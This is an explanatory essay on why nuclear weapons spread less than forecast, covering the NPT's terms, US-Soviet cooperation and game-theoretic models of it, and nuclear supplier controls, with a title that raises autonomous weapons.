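# How great-power strategy has limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and whether it could limit autonomous weapons

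## The spread of nuclear weapons and the treaty against it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Many other states could have built them. Canada, West Germany, Japan and Sweden all had the scientists and industry to do so by about 1970, but none did. Nonproliferation means keeping more states from acquiring a weapon, as distinct from disarming those that have it. For nuclear weapons, it has gone much better than most people in the 1960s expected.

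One explanation for that success is grand strategy, a state's long-term plan for using military, economic and diplomatic means to stay secure. On this account, the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, so each protected or pressured smaller states. If it is right, great powers might restrain other weapons in the same way, and autonomous weapons are an obvious candidate. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, a drone counts as autonomous if it flies to an area and its software then chooses what to hit, but not if a pilot picks the target and flies the drone to it.

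### The material is the hard part

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting enough of either is most of the work of building one. Knowledge of how to build one leaked early. In *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* (Asterisk, 2023), Carl Robichaud says the material is the limiting factor and the plants that make it are the places to watch.

Natural uranium is less than one percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for reactor fuel and about 90 percent for weapons. The two main forms of uranium are chemically alike and differ only slightly in mass, so a modern plant spins uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but it forms in reactor fuel as the reactor runs. Engineers then extract it from the used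 fuel, a step called reprocessing. The used fuel is so radioactive that they must work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

Either way, a government has to spend years building large, expensive plants, often with parts from foreign suppliers, and satellites can photograph them. The same plants can also serve civilian power stations, but *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civilian programme makes outsiders more likely to detect a weapons effort running beside it and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

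Visibility has its limits. In 1963 the CIA thought China could not have weapons uranium ready before 1966, and more probably not before 1968 or 1969. American analysts did expect a Chinese test, with plutonium. China's first device, in 1964, used highly enriched uranium, as Yusuf (2009) recounts in *Predicting Proliferation*, a survey of six decades of nuclear forecasts. So Washington knew about the programme and misread the route. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe hiding and finding such programmes as a technological arms race that is still going on. Slowness has been the more dependable constraint, because it gives other governments years in which to make offers or threats, or to send aircraft. (Breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb once it decided to, later became a central measure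 in the bargaining with Iran.)

### What the treaty requires

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, dates from 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union backed it together despite their rivalry. Nearly every state is now a party to it, 191 in all according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that test: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state must join as a non-nuclear-weapon state or stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel have. Those three could join as nuclear-weapon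 states only if the treaty were amended, and any one of the five can block an amendment.

The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. The other members promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Robichaud complains that a state can follow every rule and still come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

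Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The article also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply. It does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own plants.

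Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors compare the declaration with what they can measure. This works against a government that takes plutonium out of a declared store, but much less well against one that secretly builds a second plant. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but only in states that volunteer for it. About 140 had done so when Robichaud wrote.

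Non-nuclear states complain most about Article VI, in which every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline, and nobody inspects for compliance. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them American or Russian, and that all nine nuclear-armed states were strengthening their arsenals. According to *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), the non-nuclear states gave up their best leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without making the extension depend on disarmament. The parties meet every five years to review the treaty, but their last three conferences ended without an agreed document. At the most recent, in May 2026, they disagreed over whether to fault Iran and whether to condemn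 the US-Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities, as Arms Control Today reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

The treaty is easy to leave, at least on paper. Article X allows a state to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons, but it makes that judgment itself. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Perkovich, in *The Brittle Nuclear Order* (2017), identifies it as the only state to have joined the treaty, broken it and acquired nuclear weapons. Iran may be next to leave. Its lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board in September 2026, the Iranian state outlet Press TV reported in *Iranian lawmakers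 push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). They were debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

The treaty contains no promise of protection. Perkovich counts among its explicit or implicit bargains promises by the nuclear-weapon states not to threaten others with nuclear weapons and to help anyone who faces such a threat, but neither promise appears in any of the eleven articles. Governments made such pledges separately, and a state with a dangerous neighbour had to look outside the NPT for its security.

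### How many tried, and how many people expected to

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 states at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one (a second summary of the paper gives 16) and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, built six weapons and later dismantled them. The spread has also slowed. According to Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*, five states held their first tests in the 19 years to 1964, and only three have done so in the six decades since (India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006). This count leaves out Israel, which has never announced a test but by most accounts has had nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

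Forecasters expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. At *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb. By 1975 there were seven, counting Israel and also India, which had carried out a single test. Yusuf collects other forecasts, which named specific countries and so can be checked against what happened.

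| Forecast | States it named | Those that ever got the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to make a few weapons within five years | China, France, India |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | 8 that might go nuclear within a decade | China, India, Israel, South Africa |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | 8 that could join between 1975 and 1985, with 32 nuclear states possible by 1995 | Pakistan, South Africa |
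| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the potential and the incentives | Pakistan, South Africa |

Some of the gap between forecast and outcome reflects bad forecasting rather than the success of nonproliferation policy. Many analysts treated being able to build a bomb as much the same thing as building one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" once it had the means. US intelligence was often more careful. A 1960 estimate listed seven countries, including Italy and Canada, as able to build a bomb but uninterested, and a 1966 estimate named only India as in a position to build one over the next several years. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the word "proliferation" is a careless metaphor that has skewed how American experts read the record. Kennedy gave his numbers while arguing for a test ban, and he attached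 the condition "unless we are successful". A better question is why the 21 states on Bleek's list that took some step towards the bomb never got it.

### Four explanations

Technical difficulty is the simplest explanation for the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but it explains delays better than decisions to stop. The states that most wanted a bomb may have lacked the engineers or the organisation to build one, and export controls and sanctions made the job harder over time. Yet Pakistan and North Korea both succeeded despite being poor, and rich countries such as Japan and West Germany are unlikely to have held back because they lacked the skill.

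Other writers credit the treaty and the norm that developed around it. A government could show its neighbours that it was not building nuclear weapons by joining the treaty and regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, which gave them less reason to build their own. Revulsion at what happened to Hiroshima also made the bomb somewhat less prestigious. Robichaud suspects that this norm may matter more than guarantees, controls or pressure. The timing complicates this explanation, because France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out of the treaty at first. Francis Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, adds that the Nixon administration did little to get states to sign, and that Australia, Italy and Japan may have used the time between signing and ratifying to reconsider whether to build a bomb. A government may also join a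 treaty because it has already decided against nuclear weapons.

Domestic politics could explain why two countries with similar enemies make different choices about nuclear weapons. A government that depends on exports and foreign investment has more to lose from sanctions than one that has closed off its economy, and some leaders want the prestige of a bomb more than others do. But domestic politics is harder to separate from outside pressure than it seems, because when sanctions work, they do so by hurting people with influence at home.

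The strategic explanation starts with a state's enemies and allies. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) classify each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its strength relative to its adversaries, and how much protection its allies gave it. A state with no serious enemy has little use for a bomb, and one with a strong ally may not need its own. The ally can also insist that the state not build one. Gavin finds that the United States worked as hard to keep the bomb from friends, including West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, as from adversaries. The Soviet Union did the same within its sphere of influence, the group of states whose security choices it could largely control and other great powers largely left to it. But Yusuf notes that the superpowers also spread nuclear material and technology.

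An invented example helps distinguish the strategic tools. Velia has a research reactor, a hostile neighbour and some generals who want a nuclear weapon. Harrow, a great power, wants to prevent them from getting one. If Harrow signs a treaty to fight for Velia and stations a brigade there, it is giving a security guarantee. If it also tells the neighbour that it might answer an attack on Velia with nuclear weapons, it is practising extended deterrence. If Harrow promises only to respect Velia's borders and never to use nuclear weapons against it, it is giving a security assurance, which is easier to give but less useful to Velia in a war. Harrow can also threaten to end trade unless Velia stops its weapons work. That threat includes a promise, called coercive assurance, that trade will continue if Velia stops, since otherwise Velia would gain nothing by giving in.

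### What would tell the explanations apart

Several explanations can fit the same country. Japan has an American security guarantee, an export economy, a public that dislikes nuclear weapons and membership in the NPT, so its abstention alone cannot show which of these kept it from building a bomb. Cases where only one factor changes are more useful. If alliances matter most, a country's interest in a bomb should rise when its protector withdraws troops, and fall when the protector threatens to abandon it for pursuing one. If norms matter most, officials' private papers should show concern about the treaty, and states without a protector should abstain about as readily as allies. If domestic politics matters most, programmes should start and stop with changes of government even when the foreign threat stays the same. If technical obstacles matter most, there should be programmes that failed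 despite years of funding and political support.

The evidence for all of this is thin. Seventeen programmes is a small sample, and scholars disagree about when some of them began and ended. Governments keep nuclear decisions secret, and Gavin warns that what policymakers say and what they do often differ. It is also hard to measure the threat a state faced. Monteiro and Debs count as adversaries the countries that a potential nuclear state itself saw as direct threats that could warrant a bomb. That is sensible, but a researcher who infers the state's fear from its interest in the bomb can't then use the fear to explain the interest. The effect of threatening to punish a state for seeking the bomb is even harder to study. A government that expects punishment may never start a programme, which leaves no programme or punishment to count. A study that looks only at the sanctions governments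 imposed will therefore underestimate the effect of such threats.

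## Why the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against the spread of the bomb

By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had been rivals for two decades, and each could destroy the other's cities. They nonetheless drafted the NPT together and then pressed other states to sign it, mostly for selfish reasons.

Historians usually explain American strategy after 1945 by two aims, containment and openness. Containment meant stopping the Soviet Union and its allies from expanding, and openness meant building a world economy of free trade and private investment. Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that the United States had a third aim, which was to "slow, halt, and reverse" the spread of nuclear weapons and to limit the damage where that failed. He argues that American officials pursued this aim through policies that look unrelated, from treaties and alliances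 to sanctions and preventive military action, and that they used them on friends as well as enemies, sometimes at the expense of the other two aims.

Gavin argues that the superpowers wanted to avoid a nuclear attack and to keep their freedom of action. A weak state with a few bombs can make a strong one hesitate to send troops near it, and an ally with its own bombs can ignore advice from Washington or start a war that Washington then has to join. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that nuclear weapons make states cautious, so that "more may be better". One possible reason the superpowers still worked so hard to stop their spread is that a great power does not want to have to act cautiously itself.

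### How much nonproliferation mattered to each power

*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) assesses Gavin's article and three related ones. Of the reviewers, Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of nuclear weapons in Italy, objects most to Gavin's argument. He accepts that Washington disliked the spread of the bomb but thinks Gavin makes its policy look too continuous. In the 1950s the United States tried to stop Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, from building its own uranium enrichment plant. Yet after the crises of 1956 and 1957 shook NATO, the Eisenhower administration began sharing nuclear weapons with its European allies. In 1960 a congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe and found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak.

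Nuti attributes the later change of policy to the United States becoming vulnerable to Soviet attack. As long as the Soviet Union could not strike American cities, placing missiles with allies strengthened NATO at little risk to Americans. Once it could, a war that began in Europe might destroy the United States as well, and the Berlin and Cuban crises made that danger clear. The United States and the Soviet Union then set out to stabilise the Cold War, and Nuti sees their nonproliferation policy as partly a result of that decision rather than its cause.

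Brands is more sympathetic to Gavin's case, which he finds plausible, and says only that there is "room for debate" over whether nonproliferation was a grand strategy in its own right. But he doubts that American opposition to Pakistan's nuclear programme was as steady as some of the new scholarship suggests. He quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said that Washington still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being". At the time, the Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help.

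Macdonald worries that if civilian nuclear cooperation, tactical weapons on allied soil and even plans for a shared NATO nuclear fleet all count as nonproliferation policy, it is hard to name a policy that would count against the thesis. Roehrlich adds that American officials had reasons to exaggerate their consistency. In background papers, the Johnson administration claimed that every administration since the war had worked to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but left out Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower programme that spread nuclear technology around the world.

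Nuti, drawing on the historian Balázs Szalontai's work on Moscow and India, describes similar flexibility in Soviet policy. In 1967 and 1968 Soviet officials resented Indian criticism of the NPT because it might encourage West Germany to refuse to sign too. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise the test. West Germany had already signed the treaty, and a nuclear India looked useful against China.

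The evidence therefore supports the view that both governments usually preferred fewer nuclear states, including among their friends, but that how much they would give up for this depended on what else they needed at the time. This is a narrower claim than that of a third grand strategy. The harder question is how two rivals that did not trust each other could act on the preference together.

### Neither a bargain nor a cartel is enough

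The NPT is usually described as a grand bargain in which non-nuclear states gave up the bomb and the nuclear powers promised them civilian technology and eventual disarmament. Many governments wanted such a deal, mainly because it would bind their neighbours. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily" but had no wish to, and that its decision would depend on West Germany.

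Erlander's remark also shows why a voluntary bargain cannot hold by itself. Most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers, but some want the bomb whatever others do. If nobody stops those few, their neighbours will reconsider, and then the neighbours' neighbours. The treaty's inducements were also weak. *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) discusses Dane Swango's research on Article IV, the clause on peaceful nuclear energy, which finds that the United States was already supplying civilian technology and could go on supplying it to states that stayed out of the treaty. The promise appealed mainly to countries without nuclear industries, which were not the countries Washington was worried about.

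A rival account describes the treaty as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers forced everyone else to stay disarmed. The difficulty here is cost, and Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, provides a simple way to see it. He starts with two neighbours, each deciding whether to arm. Building weapons costs *c*. The intensity of their rivalry is *z*, which is larger than *c*. Their payoffs are:

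- 0 each if neither arms
- −*c* each if both arm
- *z* − *c* for a state that arms alone, and −*z* for its unarmed neighbour

Each state does better by arming whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither armed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now let the nuclear powers offer each state a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threaten a sanction *d* for staying out. A state whose neighbour has joined compares *a* with *z* − *c* − *d*. A state whose neighbour has refused compares *a* − *z* with −*c* − *d*. Both comparisons reduce to the same condition:

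*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

The reward and the sanction together must at least match the gain from arming alone. (Verdier adds a separate penalty for states that join and then cheat, since inspectors may not catch them.)

In an invented example, weapons cost 3 and are worth 4 to each of 90 states with mild rivalries and 10 to each of ten states with bitter ones. Without sanctions, a state with a mild rivalry needs a reward of 1 to forgo weapons, and a state with a bitter one needs 7. A single treaty that satisfied every state would have to pay 7 to all 100, for a total of 700. If the powers instead pay 1 to every state and add 6 through a private deal with each of the ten bitter rivals, they spend 160. Private deals take time and effort to negotiate, so they make sense only where the treaty alone is not enough.

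Verdier sorts countries into three groups. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and others with little to fear joined early on the treaty's own terms. Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, along with Japan and South Korea, also had a superpower's protection. Winning over the last group, which included India, Israel and Pakistan, would have required too many concessions, so the superpowers left those countries outside the treaty and punished some of them.

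Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two accounts in a game-theoretic model. They conclude that the superpowers could coerce a few determined states only because most states complied willingly. The willing states complied partly because they expected the superpowers to deal with the determined ones, so neither coercion nor willing compliance would have worked alone.

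### Why each power had to restrain its own side

Verdier's model treats the nuclear powers as a single player. Coe and Vaynman ask how two enemies came to act together. They call this cooperation collusion because the United States and the Soviet Union reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states.

The two powers could share the work of enforcement, but each had to be sure that the other would not take advantage. If the United States pressured an ally to give up its weapons programme while the Soviet Union helped one of its own allies get the bomb, the United States would have weakened its own bloc for nothing. If Moscow offered protection to every state that Washington threatened, American threats would lose most of their effect.

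Harrow, the imaginary great power that protects Velia, now has a rival, Ostrand, which protects another small state. Both small states want the bomb. Holding an ally back lowers its protector's payoff by 1, through aid, troops and quarrels. If the ally gets the bomb, its protector gains 3 from the added strength against the other bloc, but loses something because the ally stops taking orders. That loss is initially set at 1. If the rival's ally gets the bomb, the protector loses 5. Harrow's payoffs are then as follows, and Ostrand's mirror them.

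| | Ostrand restrains its ally | Ostrand lets its ally arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Harrow restrains Velia** | −1 | −6 |
| **Harrow lets Velia arm** | 2 | −3 |

The protectors now face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Harrow does better by letting its ally Velia arm, whatever Ostrand does, and Ostrand is in the same position with its own ally. Both allies therefore get the bomb, and each protector ends up with −3 when it could have had −1.

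Suppose the two powers then discover that armed allies are more trouble than expected, so that losing control over an ally lowers each one's payoff by 3 rather than 1. Harrow now gets 0 from letting Velia arm if Ostrand shows restraint, and −5 if it does not. Harrow still gains by cheating, but only 1 instead of 3. Mutual restraint now beats mutual proliferation by 4 rather than 2. Suppose also that the powers face this choice every year, and that each would respond to a breach by giving up restraint for good. Restraint can then last if each values next year's payoff at least 20 percent as much as this year's. Before the change, the threshold was 60 percent.

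If the loss rose to 5, each power would hold back its own ally whatever the other did, so the two would not need to collude. They have reason to collude only when the loss is in a middle range, where an ally's bomb does some harm but each power is still tempted to seek a one-sided advantage.

Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers entered that range in the 1960s. They could have promoted a treaty as early as the 1950s, but each still saw gains in helping selected clients develop the bomb. France then defied the United States within NATO, and China broke with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman call them "newly nuclear—and newly obstreperous—allies". Both superpowers concluded that a nuclear ally was worth less than they had supposed.

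To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman assembled data on how the two superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT. If the theory is right, both should have pressed such states, and neither should have rescued a state that the other was pressing. Coe and Vaynman find support for this. The superpowers worked together when a state's nuclear activity looked suspicious, and did not try to assist or reassure aspiring nuclear states.

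The clearest example of this cooperation is from 1977. According to War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, the Soviet Union learned, probably from a spy, that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington and implored it to act. The Americans checked the information with their own satellites and joined other Western governments in putting heavy diplomatic pressure on Pretoria. South Africa falsely promised that its programme was peaceful. The Soviet Union could have merely exposed an embarrassing friend of the West, but it went to its rival because the United States had influence in Pretoria.

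Nuti criticises the data for dividing the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, which misses the grey area between them. The data also make it hard to explain why a superpower would punish a programme in one decade and ignore it in the next. Soviet silence about India in 1974 is similarly hard to explain. Moscow did not help India build the device, so it did not break the pattern, but it did not enforce anything either. Non-interference by both powers could reflect collusion, or could mean only that neither cared much.

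Coe and Vaynman also infer that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect. A simple comparison of members with non-members might miss such an effect. If the superpowers also press states outside the treaty, and the treaty makes every state feel safer, non-members will also hold back from seeking nuclear weapons, and the two groups will look alike. But this makes the claim difficult to check, because there is no comparison group of states beyond the superpowers' influence.

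### Germany, China and the edges of control

The United States and the Soviet Union could work together only if each could keep its own allies from getting the bomb. Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that each superpower protected many non-nuclear states, which could do without the bomb if they trusted that protection. The two powers also divided the work by sphere of influence, with the United States dealing with West Germany and South Korea, and the Soviet Union with Poland and Czechoslovakia.

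The Soviet Union learned early that giving an ally nuclear help could go wrong. In October 1957 it promised China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make more. It withdrew the promise in June 1959 and called its advisers home the following year. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account, reports that the quarrel between the two governments ended the cooperation "before tangible transfers were made". The Soviet Union never delivered the bomb, but its engineers had already helped to plan the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which later produced the uranium for China's 1964 test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research group, states the lesson Moscow drew, which was that China had exploited Soviet assistance to develop its own weapons.

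The dates don't fit Coe and Vaynman's account perfectly. Moscow stopped helping China's nuclear program five years before China had a bomb, so it was not reacting to disobedience by an ally that had nuclear weapons. The two governments already disagreed about much else, including how hard to confront the United States, and Moscow did not want to arm a government it could no longer steer. *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* dates Moscow's strict nuclear export policy to 1958, a year before it stopped helping China.

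Control was much tighter in Eastern Europe, where none of the Soviet Union's allies built a bomb. The Soviet Union stationed troops in most of the Warsaw Pact countries, kept the warheads in the custody of its own officers, and took back used fuel from the power reactors it supplied, so its allies had no stock from which to extract plutonium.

Romania came closest to an exception. Soviet troops left in 1958, and from the early 1960s Romania's leaders followed an increasingly independent foreign policy. They bought a research reactor from the United States and power reactors from Canada. In September 1975, according to Romanian records that Eliza Gheorghe cites in Gavin and colleagues, the Chinese vice-premier Ji Dengkui told the Romanian official Ilie Verdet that Washington thought it could tear up treaties at will. Verdet agreed that many treaties had "remained just blank pieces of paper",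 although Romania was a member of the NPT at the time. Romanian scientists later secretly extracted a small amount of plutonium, which inspectors discovered only after the communist government had fallen. Moscow could keep Romania in the alliance and the treaty, but it could not choose Romania's suppliers or monitor its laboratories.

For the Soviet Union, West Germany mattered more than any of these. Germany had invaded it in 1941, and West Germany was now rich, industrialised and a member of NATO. American officials wanted to give Bonn some part in nuclear defence so that it would not seek its own bomb. From 1960 they promoted the Multilateral Force, a fleet armed with American nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. Washington would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, at least at first.

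The United States saw this plan as a way to prevent proliferation, but the Soviet Union considered it proliferation because German officers would serve beside nuclear missiles and a later American president might give up the veto. According to PIR Center, the plan was still under consideration when negotiations on the NPT began in Geneva, and Moscow would not accept a treaty that allowed it.

President Johnson stopped pushing for the jointly owned fleet at the end of 1964, partly because few allies were enthusiastic, and in late 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union settled the wording of Article I. Its ban on handing over nuclear weapons, or control of them, ruled out such a fleet. It allowed the American bombs already stored in West Germany and other NATO countries to remain there in American custody. It also allowed allies to consult about nuclear planning, and NATO set up a new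 committee for this. Each side got what it cared about most. The West Germans had hoped for more but had to accept the result, and Washington also pressed Bonn hard over the bomb and the treaty in these years. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975.

For the Soviet Union, the evidence favours Nuti over Coe and Vaynman. Fear of West Germany did more to bring Moscow to negotiate than any general conclusion about troublesome allies. In a document that Szalontai found and Nuti quotes, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, whereas a German one could lead to a third world war. Coe and Vaynman's account fits the United States better, because Washington gave up a plan for its own alliance to get the treaty.

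James Cameron argues in *What History Can Teach* that arms control helped Washington and Moscow contain challenges to their joint dominance. Both feared that such challenges could upset the balance between them and lead to war. American officials had to weigh that shared interest against their promises to defend their allies. On this reading, German, Chinese and French bombs were all objectionable because each let a third government make a decision about nuclear war.

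France and China show the limits of the superpowers' control. France was an ally of the United States and had its own scientists, reactors and money. Washington refused to help it and failed to dissuade it, and France tested its first bomb in 1960. In 1966 it left NATO's military command. China had broken with the Soviet Union before it tested. Kennedy's and Johnson's officials sounded out Moscow about joint action against the Chinese programme, in 1963 and again weeks before the 1964 test, but Soviet leaders declined. They disliked the Chinese bomb but were unwilling to join the Americans in attacking a communist state. Neither France nor China joined the NPT until 1992.

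So the superpowers could restrain an ally that depended on them and had few other options, but not one that had the means to build a bomb and was ready to lose their protection. When such a state left one superpower's sphere of influence without entering the other's, the two powers had no agreed way to deal with it.

### Controlling the suppliers

A government that wants a bomb usually has to buy some of what it needs from abroad, which gave the superpowers another way to intervene. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of the bomb as the result of dealings among three groups. Buyers want nuclear technology, some of them for weapons. Suppliers want to sell it. The great powers, which Gheorghe calls thwarters, try to limit what suppliers may sell and to attach safeguards to whatever is still sold.

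Competition among suppliers favours the buyer. A supplier that insists on inspections may lose the contract to one that does not. If ten countries are selling, a buyer that invites four at a time to bid can choose from 210 groups of bidders. Even a buyer that talks to only one seller benefits, because the seller knows the buyer could go elsewhere. Over time, suppliers loosen their terms. Some buyers use what they bought to build a bomb, and others become what Gheorghe calls hedgers, states that have working enrichment or reprocessing plants and could build one quickly.

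In Gheorghe's theory, whether the great powers can stop the spread of nuclear weapons depends on how many great powers there are and how fiercely they compete. A single dominant power has the best chance, because no rival will undercut it. Two powers can succeed if relations between them are tolerable. Three or more have the most trouble. The theory therefore predicts the most new nuclear states in the early Cold War and fewer afterwards. Gheorghe finds this pattern, with seven new nuclear states from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014, when South Africa also gave up its weapons.

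These counts are weaker evidence than they appear. The seven early cases include the United States and the Soviet Union, which no one could have stopped. Excluding them leaves five new nuclear states in 30 years, or one every six years, compared with two in 16 years, or one every eight, in the late Cold War. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance. The drop after 1990 is larger, but by then most states that badly wanted a bomb already had one or had given up. Gheorghe's account of how competition loosens the terms of sale is more convincing than the count, and the years after India's test illustrate it well.

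India made the plutonium for its 1974 device in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. At about the same time, France and West Germany were offering reprocessing and enrichment plants to countries that might want weapons. In 1975 the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London to agree on common rules, and they became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The first members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. They agreed to require safeguards on what they sold and to show restraint in selling plants that can produce bomb material. The group is not based on a treaty, and each government applies the rules through its own export laws.

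NTI reports that Moscow regularly sided with the strict exporters in the talks, and so agreed with Washington more often than the American allies France, West Germany and Japan did. William Burr's research, which Gavin and colleagues review, shows that the Soviet Union supported the group early while France held out, for reasons that American officials never quite worked out. Kissinger complained that it was the "Western European allies who have been most troublesome". The French and Germans mostly wanted the business. Soviet officials needed the earnings from reactor exports less and had more reason to fear where the plutonium might end up.

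France eventually joined, probably because it did not want to be isolated, and afterwards consulted Washington more closely about sensitive sales. West Germany would not cancel its 1975 contract to build reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant for Brazil, but American pressure slowed the work, and Brazil never got most of what it had ordered. Verdier points out that until 1977 the superpowers also had a near monopoly on nuclear fuel, which they used to demand full safeguards even from customers outside the NPT.

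The exporters' club could make a bomb more expensive and slower to get, but only with Soviet agreement, because a refused buyer would otherwise have gone to Moscow. Supplier control did not stop Pakistan, which bought centrifuge parts piece by piece and copied European designs. It also doesn't explain why Brazil and Argentina, both outside the treaty at the time, ended their nuclear rivalry. The two countries did so largely through an arrangement of their own, partly to keep Washington out of it.

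### What is left of the cooperation

For a time after 1991 the United States did not need an equal partner. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* describes how American diplomats secured the NPT's indefinite extension in 1995 against the wishes of most other states, something the two superpowers together had never managed. During the Cold War, a state that resisted could often exploit the divisions between the superpowers, but now it had no other superpower to turn to. This supports Gheorghe's ranking and suggests that Cold War collusion was an inferior substitute for dominance.

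Russia was still a useful partner. It helped to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet republics, voted for sanctions on North Korea and Iran, and took part in the talks that led to the 2015 Iran deal. Relations broke down in stages after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Moscow ended most of the joint work on securing nuclear material, boycotted the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit in Washington, and suspended an agreement that required both countries to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. In *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue*, Orlov and Semenov (2021) still drew the lesson that the two governments had kept cooperating on nonproliferation through earlier quarrels. Potter and Bidgood (2021) called their own history of the subject *End of an Era*, a description that seemed more accurate after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

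New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, has also ended. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Its end matters for nonproliferation because non-nuclear states regard such limits as part of what the nuclear powers owe them under Article VI. But it does not show that cooperation against the spread of the bomb must end too. Washington and Moscow wrote the NPT four years before they agreed on any limits to their own missiles, when both arsenals were large and the Soviet one was growing fast.

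Failed review conferences are a weak sign that great-power cooperation has broken down, for a similar reason. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 also ended without an agreed final document, even though the superpowers were working together closely at the time. In the Cold War the main division was between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but in 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text, over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant its troops had occupied. In 2026 the dispute over Iran set the United States against states that wanted to condemn its attacks.

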